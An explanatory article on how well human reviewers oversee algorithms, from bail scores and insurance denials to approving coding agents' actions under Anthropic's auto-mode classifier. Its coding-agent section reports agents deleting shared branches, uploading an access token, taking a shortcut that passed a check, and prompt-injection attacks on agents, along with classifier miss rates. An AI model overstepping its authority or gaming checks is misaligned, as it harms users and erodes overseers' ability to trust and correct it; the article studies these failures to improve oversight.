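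The 20% figure is for a policy the county never had, and it depends on the cutoff the researchers assumed. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean that children were better protected, and the study's results on accuracy were mixed. Still, the result was the opposite of that in the American hiring experiment, where people copied a tool's bias almost exactly. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the whole situation and tried to make up for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

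Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed hotline staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. One source of disagreement was that the tool predicted what might happen over two years, while the screeners were mainly worried about whether a child was safe now. A family with a long history in the county's records can get a high score even when the complaint is trivial. A screener who decides against investigating may agree with the prediction but think it has little to do with the call.

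Staff also reported pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool. They had received little explanation of how it worked, so they had to form their own theories by watching which families got which scores. The overrides in Allegheny therefore happened partly in spite of how the county had set up the review.

### The same score for Black and white defendants

Discretion reduced a racial gap in Allegheny, but it seems to have widened one in Kentucky. According to The Intercept, a 2019 study found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, compares Black and white defendants with identical risk scores and finds that the new recommendations helped the Black defendants less.

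This was mainly because of differences between judges. Those who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation at all. This can produce a large gap even if every judge treats defendants equally. In an invented example, two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants, and within each county the judges follow the recommendation equally often for both races.

| | Recommendation followed | White defendants released without bail | Black defendants released without bail |
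|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 70% | 630 of 900 | 70 of 100 |
| County B | 40% | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Both | 55% | 59% | 45% |

The 14-point gap arises because most of the Black defendants live where judges ignore the recommendation, so a review of any single judge's overrides would find nothing wrong. This fits with Stevenson's finding of no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may feel the recommendation gives them less political cover. The 2025 version focuses on the effect of recommendations in general and doesn't list the racial comparison among its main results, so that comparison deserves somewhat less weight.

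Court records can't easily show whether a judge would respond differently to the same score for a different person. Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied this question online in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They showed people short profiles of real defendants and asked how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested. Some participants also saw a risk assessment.

In Green and Chen's study, seeing the score made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone and were poor at judging how well they or the algorithm had done. They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race, a pattern Green and Chen call "disparate interactions". The score raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones, and when they deviated from it, they were more likely to go above it if the defendant was Black. Even a perfectly fair algorithm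 could therefore lead to unequal decisions, because people choose when to follow it.

Their second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), moved from predictions to decisions by asking 2,140 members of the public whether to release defendants or approve government loans. Seeing a risk assessment improved people's predictions, but it also changed how much weight they gave risk when deciding. In the bail task they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid.

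None of these participants were judges, and no one went to jail because of their answers. The 1.9% is small, and a judge who has made thousands of bail decisions has probably settled how much risk she will tolerate. The experiments still give a reason to look at which way overrides go, and for whom, as well as how many there are.

### Aversion after seeing an error

Some overrides may come from algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported the classic experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants used information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model did the same task more accurately.

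Before the paid round, participants saw how the model's predictions compared with the students' real results, how their own predictions compared, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own. In the first study, about two thirds of the people who had not seen the model perform chose the model's, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Many of those who had seen it perform had just seen it predict better than they did, but they had also seen it make mistakes, and they were less forgiving of its mistakes than of their own.

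A bail judge may read in the newspaper that a defendant committed a crime after the algorithm recommended his release, but nobody finds out when a defendant detained on its recommendation would have been harmless. A judge who learned only from the errors she could see would come to distrust recommendations to release but still trust recommendations to detain.

The 62 judges did the reverse, overriding recommendations to detain more than four times as often as recommendations to release. So visible errors can't explain most of their overrides. This kind of aversion better explains why the weaker judges tended to detain low-risk people after someone else was arrested for a violent crime, although those judges may simply have feared crime or criticism and had no particular opinion of the algorithm.

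### Why some reviewers override and others don't

Judges overrule the score partly because they have the legal authority to decide bail, and the score is one item in the file. They are also used to disagreeing with recommendations from lawyers and officials. *Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges vary widely in how they use the state's sentencing tool, which reformers have held up as a national model, and disagree about whether they should use it. At sentencing, judges may also pursue aims other than preventing crime, such as punishment, so a departure from the score is even weaker evidence of whether they believed it.

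However, having the formal authority to overrule software does not ensure that officials will use it. Albright cites a study by Hausman (2024) of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains migrants. When the agency's software stopped recommending release, release rates fell by 50%, even though officers could still release people. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the loss of the release recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

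Information from outside the algorithm makes a bigger difference to whether overrides are any good. The hotline staff could draw on what the caller said, and the better judges used facts that the score left out. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had only one recording and an AI's opinion of it. But extra facts can also do harm, as the out-of-state addresses did, because they give a reviewer more reasons to disagree without helping her judge which ones are sound.

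One way to use what reviewers know is to give them advice mainly where they are unsure. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* tested this in an online task in which each person made 25 hiring decisions. The most helpful recommendations were designed on the assumption that people would follow them only when uncertain. People who received these recommendations did better than people alone and better than any of the algorithms alone. The paper also cites a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which found that the person with the algorithm did best.

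Fear of blame can lead judges to follow recommendations to release or to detain. In Kentucky, the recommendation protected judges from blame when they released people. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared the decisions of some judges in the mid-Atlantic city before and after they stood for re-election. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so public scrutiny made these judges agree with the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

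The effect of time pressure is more complicated than the simulator studies suggest. The city's judges decided quickly and still overrode 18% of recommendations. A shortage of time stops people from looking for evidence, but someone with firm habits can disagree without looking for any, because doing what she has always done takes no longer than following the algorithm. The participants in the hiring experiment also had only a few minutes, but they had no habits to rely on and no preference among the candidates, so they followed the ticks.

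## Officials and insurance doctors who sign off in bulk

Polish job-centre clerks could also overrule an algorithm but hardly ever did. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and a clerk accepted or refused each result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, cites early statistics showing that clerks refused just under 1 in 100 results. Other accounts put the share at about 0.6%, compared with 18% for the 62 bail judges.

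### Twenty-four answers and three profiles

The tool used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. A clerk collected the rest in an interview at the computer. The clerk had to match each answer to an option on a list, although the questions sounded open-ended. For example, "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?" had 22 options. Each entry received a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a report series on technology and human rights, and the final calculation determined the person's profile.

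The shares in this table come from a 2018 article for HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

| Profile | Who it was for | Share | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work by themselves | 2% | Job offers, sometimes training or money to start a business |
| II | People who needed more support | 65% | Nearly everything the job centre offered |
| III | People furthest from work, for example because of illness or addiction | 33% | A short list of special programmes, which many offices could not provide |

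A person in the wrong profile could therefore miss out on training that the same office gave others. Unemployed people could refuse to be profiled, but those who did lost their unemployed status, which came with free public health insurance, for 120 days the first time and up to 270 days for repeated refusals. Poland's data protection authority told the Constitutional Tribunal (2018) that consent on these terms was not voluntary.

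The clerk was also formally free to override the profile. The government told the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, in a memorandum that the clerk who held the interview made the final decision. But AlgorithmWatch reports that the labour ministry also wanted offices across the country to decide in a more standardised way, which is hard to combine with clerks using their own judgment. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Such a clerk faces the extra penalty for a wrong override that McLaughlin and Spiess include in their model, so she may accept a profile she thinks is probably wrong.

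An override could also make little difference. Moving someone from profile III to profile II made her eligible for more programmes but did not add places to them. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes understaffed offices with very few places to offer. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any employment programme.

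### What the 0.6% leaves out

Clerks accepted nearly every profile, but it is unlikely that nearly every profile was right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that the data about unemployed people were unreliable. They also found that the designers had misapplied their psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than the results of their analysis. The state's audit office found that people in most of the job centres it inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could put them in the wrong profile.

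Nobody seems to have measured how many profiles were wrong. If 5% were wrong, 1,000 profiles contained 50 errors, and six overrides could have corrected at most 12% of them.

That limit applies only to corrections made with the "refuse" button. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm still seldom overrode it. It found that some clerks worked around the tool without openly correcting it. A clerk who chose the answers could, for instance, pick one of the 22 obstacles that led to a better profile and then accept the result, so the records would show complete agreement with the computer. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations, while in many other offices the computer in effect made the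 final decision.

The override rate therefore understates how much judgment clerks used, by an unknown amount. Workarounds are also a poor substitute for overrides. They leave no record that the tool was wrong, so the ministry can't learn from them, and they help only people whose clerk is willing to bend the rules.

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Niklas and Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska co-wrote the original 2015 report on the scheme for Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights group. The report used statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. But the government's own survey also found dissatisfaction. Of the 327 job centres that answered in 2016, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed.

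The scheme ended because the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that parliament should have specified in the law itself which personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the minister. The data protection authority had also pointed out that the law did not prevent profiles from being produced purely by automated processing, but the Tribunal did not strike the scheme down for that. Nor did it find the lack of a separate appeal against a profile unconstitutional. The ruling gave the government a year, and the repeal bill proposed ending profiling on 14 June 2019, although AlgorithmWatch gave December as the deadline.

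### Cigna's batches

Polish clerks met the people they were classifying. Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had much less contact with the patients whose claims they reviewed, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compared the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the system approved the claim. If not, the claim went to a company doctor to deny.

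Former Cigna employees told reporters that the insurer's doctors signed denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx simply matched codes, was not artificial intelligence, and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. Although patients could still be left with the bill, Cigna said that nobody went without care because of the check, since it happened after treatment, and that patients and doctors could resubmit a claim or appeal.

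The disagreement is about whether a code mismatch calls for a clerical check or a medical judgment. If the check is clerical, as Cigna's description suggests, a doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could have sent the denials in its own name. If someone has to judge whether the patient needed the test, 1.2 seconds is not enough.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had denied them the individual review by a doctor they were owed. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

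### How many files fit into a day

If a file takes five minutes to read, a doctor can read 12 an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour day with no breaks. At 1.2 seconds each, she could sign 24,000. More generally, if reviewers spend an average of m seconds per case and reading a file takes t seconds, the share of files they can have read is at most

m / t

The five minutes is an assumption, and a simple claim might take less.

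| Time needed to read one file | Most files a doctor can read in eight hours | Largest share read, at an average of 1.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 0.4% |
| 1 minute | 480 | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 2,880 | 12% |

Even if reading a file took only ten seconds, Cigna's doctors could have read no more than about one in eight. The average time per file would be misleading if they had already studied the files in another program, but the former employees' accounts rule that out for the batches they described.

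At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading the cases for five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 74 doctors.

This calculation can prove that reviewers didn't read the files, but not that they did. A doctor who hasn't read the file may still sign a correct denial, but her signature isn't evidence of whether the denial is correct.

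Signing off in batches is also an extreme case of the unequal effort that social media companies build into their settings. If a reviewer accepts 50 denials in ten seconds, each one takes a fifth of a second, and reading a single file for five minutes takes 1,500 times as long.

### What appeals can show

The 90% error rate often attributed to Cigna comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over a different tool. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to override patients' doctors and cut off payment, and that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge dismissed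 most of the claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead.

Even if the allegation is true, it does not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong. The same complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and v the share of those that end in a reversal. If every reversal corrects an error and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the share of all denials that were wrong is somewhere between

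a × v and a × v + (1 − a)

By the complaint's figures, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. The other 9,980 denials could be anywhere from all correct to all wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The patients who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases than the rest, or a relative with time to pursue the appeal, in which case 90% is too high for denials in general. But a patient too ill to appeal may also have a strong case. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the appeal may include records she never had.

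A high reversal rate on appeal is still a warning. If a second person reaches the opposite conclusion from the same records nine times out of ten, the first reviewer missed something in those cases. To find the error rate for all denials, an insurer would have to recheck a random sample of them, including those nobody appealed.

### A biased reviewer or no room to review

Someone who never sees the evidence has nothing to weigh against the machine's output, so not all of this is automation bias. One test is what the reviewer would do in the same time without the recommendation. The pilots and radiologists in earlier experiments could have worked unaided and often done better, but a doctor with 1.2 seconds could not decide a claim without a recommendation.

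*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish scheme, argues that research has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their circumstances. It groups those circumstances into policy, organisation, professional role and technology. Wagner et al. (2025) suggest asking what options a reviewer has, what data she sees, whether she has enough time and what liability she carries. The answers point to different remedies:

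| What stops the reviewer | How an organisation could check | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Compare the recorded pace with the time a file takes to read | Fewer cases or more reviewers |
| Too little authority | Ask what happened to staff who overrode often | Protection from reprisals, and equal scrutiny of wrong acceptances |
| Too little information | See whether an independent expert could find the error from the same screen | Access to the file or to the person concerned |
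| Automation bias | Plant errors once reviewers have time, authority and information, and compare them with people working unaided | Changes to when and how the advice appears |

By this test, the Polish clerks mainly lacked time and authority. They had more information than the software because they had just interviewed the person. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors lacked time and information. Automation bias may also have affected some of the clerks and doctors, but the records would look the same whether or not it did. Training on automation bias would not have given either group more time for each case.

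These causes can also reinforce each other. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure, productivity targets and supervisors' approval make it rational to accept the machine's output, and that people who do so for long enough become worse at noticing errors. If he is right, these reviewers probably won't start catching errors as soon as their employer gives them enough time. The article is an opinion piece that draws on his own experiments, which did not involve benefits offices or insurers.

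In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that a government agency should have to show in advance, with evidence, that its staff can do the reviews it plans to rely on, and that the public should have to approve the plan before the agency uses the algorithm. Otherwise, he argues, oversight lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the reviewers. An agency could partly test its staff's capacity on paper by multiplying the expected number of cases by the time it takes to read one.

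If reading every file would take more time than the organisation will pay for, reading a random sample is better than signing everything unread. A doctor who reads 96 randomly chosen denials a day will find about five errors daily if 5% are wrong. After 20 days she will have read 1,920 files and can estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. She may also have found a faulty rule, which would let the insurer reopen every claim the rule affected.

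## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is software that takes a goal in plain language, like "fix the login page", and works towards it by editing files, running commands and testing the result. Cigna's doctors could sign 50 denials in about ten seconds, whereas programmers usually get requests to approve an agent's actions one at a time, though there can be hundreds in a day.

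An agent that can run commands on someone's computer can also do damage there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, lists incidents from the company's log, including two in which an agent went further than the user had intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches, which hold separate lines of work on the same code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

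To prevent this, Claude Code used to stop by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could approve the action, reject it, or tell the program not to ask again.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

The March article reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may not mean that users became more careless.

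These are override rates of 7% and 3%, which prove little unless we know how often the agent is wrong. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and no others approves 99.9%. Users who approve 97% reject about thirty times as many as that reviewer, though they may have other reasons to reject a command, such as seeing that the agent has misunderstood the task. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

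Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

Reading a prompt carefully also can't help much if the prompt doesn't show what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show.

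### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's August article reports a test that used planted errors to measure how often people catch them, which approval rates don't show. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

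The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, which replaces the human reviewer with a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked), blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also says that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
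|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode and the testers together would have caught 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

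Press accounts correctly reported that the share of testers who blocked a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester got only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and nobody measured whether individuals became less careful. If Anthropic placed the command at random, fatigue is still the most likely explanation. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the placement was random or how many testers were in the later group.

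The article also doesn't describe the testers' programming experience. It calls them "professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which the developer Willison (2026) transcribes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". They had no project of their own to lose, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Programmers might be more careful with their own files. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones.

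The article doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode would have rejected harmless commands. The nearest figure is from March, when an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. If that rate still holds and ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, auto mode would stop about nine of the ten and also block about 40 harmless ones. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the job.

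Anthropic published the test to justify a change to its own product. The same article says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), so the company had a commercial reason to want this result. The choice of testers probably doesn't fully explain a catch rate as low as 13.6%, but the gap between people and the classifier could be much smaller in ordinary work.

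### Has anyone else found the same?

No independent group seems to have repeated the planted-command test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority had explicit approval from a person.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how programmers review an agent's finished code. Each of the 36 participants completed six short tasks with an agent, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 such defects with usable results (39%), although they knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met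 all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This catch rate is much higher than 13.6%, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Dissanayake's participants spent several minutes on one piece of code, and getting it right was their only task. The testers in Anthropic's study were working on something else when the prompt appeared.

Some tasks also contained an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after one of these tasks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If a visible failure keeps people alert for only one task, an employer would have to plant errors very often to get the same effect. But the 11 cases come from only six people, so this needs a larger study.

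Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. Between the two halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks. The experiment had no group without this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### One plan or a hundred prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

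Programmers may catch more errors when they review a coding agent's plan than when they approve single commands. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, because the programmer may have wanted a different approach or thought of something she forgot to mention. A fair comparison would put the same dangerous step into some plans and some single commands, then count how often programmers stop it in each case.

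There are still good reasons to expect reviewing a plan to work better than approving each command. A programmer who spends three seconds on each of 100 prompts uses five minutes in total, which is enough to read a short plan properly. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt has a 0.1% chance of involving a dangerous command, while a session of 100 commands has about a 10% chance of including at least one. Checking the plan for a whole session is therefore far more likely to be worth the effort than checking a single command, provided that the danger is visible in the plan.

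Reviewing a coding agent's plan often won't reveal problems that arise when the agent carries it out. In one example from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A plan to do so would have looked fine, but the agent then searched the shared repository and tried to delete branches there, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

This suggests adding friction when the user approves the plan and again just before an action that she can't undo or that affects other people. Edits to files inside a project need much less, because programmers can restore earlier versions. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend showing more clearly whether an action is reversible. They also think users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single command. Otherwise a user who refuses one way of deleting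 the files may soon get a request to approve another.

Users can also write rules in advance so that the agent never needs to interrupt them. The rules that Yan's participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. People seem to find it hard to anticipate what an agent might do.

The second stop would also need a better approval prompt than most tools have. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs in use and finds that approvals of single commands, the most common kind, come with the least information. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues propose first running each command in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the workspace, and judging it by what it does there. They tested their system on a benchmark they had built, in which the harm was hidden inside the tools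 that a command starts. With their system, 7.8% of outcomes were harmful, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. The approver in these tests was a program, but a person could also use the system's report of what a command had changed.

### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can switch back with a keyboard shortcut, but most people who have never thought about permission settings probably won't, just as most of Ofcom's participants kept the content setting they started with.

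Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, and sends riskier actions, such as shell commands, to the classifier. The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action.

In March, Anthropic published this trade-off between two kinds of mistake:

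| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast first check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With a slower second check of whatever the first one flags | 0.4% | 17% |

The right-hand column covers 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the 17% is about nine actions, and the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

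The case for the classifier is strongest when the alternative is no review at all, which many users had already chosen. A classifier also doesn't get tired, and in the planted-command test its block rate stayed flat however long the session was. In support of the classifier, Anthropic cites real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

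However, these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the article doesn't report how often people agreed with its grades.

The case for auto mode is weaker for users who review every action carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The user knows what she meant by her instructions, but the classifier has to infer this from the conversation. OwnYourAI's *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a summary of an independent stress test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, largely because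 file edits bypassed the classifier.

Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 720 such attacks on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants independent confirmation, and gives the example of a malicious package whose installation command looks like an ordinary step in running software tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm, which protects the user even if nobody reviews the commands.

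On balance, the evidence favours the classifier for routine commands, but it doesn't rule out having the programmer review the rare action whose legitimacy depends on what she wanted.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to supervise the agent while doing her own work, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. She therefore starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she writes less code herself, she also loses the skill to recognise mistakes, as Bainbridge argued long ago about automation.

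Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to evaluate agents and sometimes to train them. If tired users approve whatever has a confident summary, training could produce agents that write more confident summaries, which would make problems even harder for users to notice. The paper doesn't show that this has happened.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are familiar, such as having reviewers record their own view first and planting errors. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also want agents to finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Programmers, they think, should regularly do some work without an agent. They admit that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data against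 staff.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference explains why the task is harder, but not why people couldn't learn it. Another objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that current safety rules require supervision.

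Mitchell and colleagues claim that attention fades during long sessions, and Anthropic's test supports this if the command's position was random. They also claim that months of supervising agents make people worse at it. For this, they rely mostly on research about other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early evidence such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who had used agents a lot were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects than people who hadn't, but with only 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A study that follows the same programmers for a year would be much more informative.

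### Right answers from the wrong method

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, approach the problem through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. (Passi is also an author of the previous paper, so the two aren't independent.) They name four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** users understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
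- **Observation:** they can see and interpret its steps as well as its results.
- **Control:** they can limit its tools, data and actions.
- **Intervention:** they can stop or correct it in time.

The last condition depends on the other three, since a pause button only helps someone who can tell when to press it. Passi and Singh say the companies building agents tend to offer intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what the agent has done.

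One laboratory case shows why it matters to observe how an agent works. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used the speeds of a single fly. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the result. A reviewer who checked only the number would have been right to accept it, but would not have learned how the agent might handle another set of flies.

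People can't realistically read everything agents write. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend showing people a few cues that reveal a failure. In another task at the laboratory, the lead researcher looked at a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

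This kind of check works because the researcher knows how flies walk. Employers therefore need to assign supervision to people with relevant expertise and give them the time and authority to stop the agent. Otherwise, Passi and Singh warn, supervisors become "moral crumple zones". Their fieldwork describes in detail how supervision can fail, but it covers only one laboratory, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

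### Supervising an agent on a deceptive website

Some agents use websites on a person's behalf and encounter the same deceptive designs that people do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human supervision helps agents avoid these designs. Each of the 22 participants did eight online tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Each task contained one of 16 deceptive designs. Participants could pause the recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

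According to the paper, participants were less likely to be deceived in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but its figures show that they did better in ten, the same in four and worse in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the percentages for individual tasks are very rough.

In the first phase of the research, Operator avoided 11 of the designs on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors probably did well on those 11 partly because they only had to let the agent continue. The five designs where Operator asked are a better test of the supervisors themselves.

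| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful preselected setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

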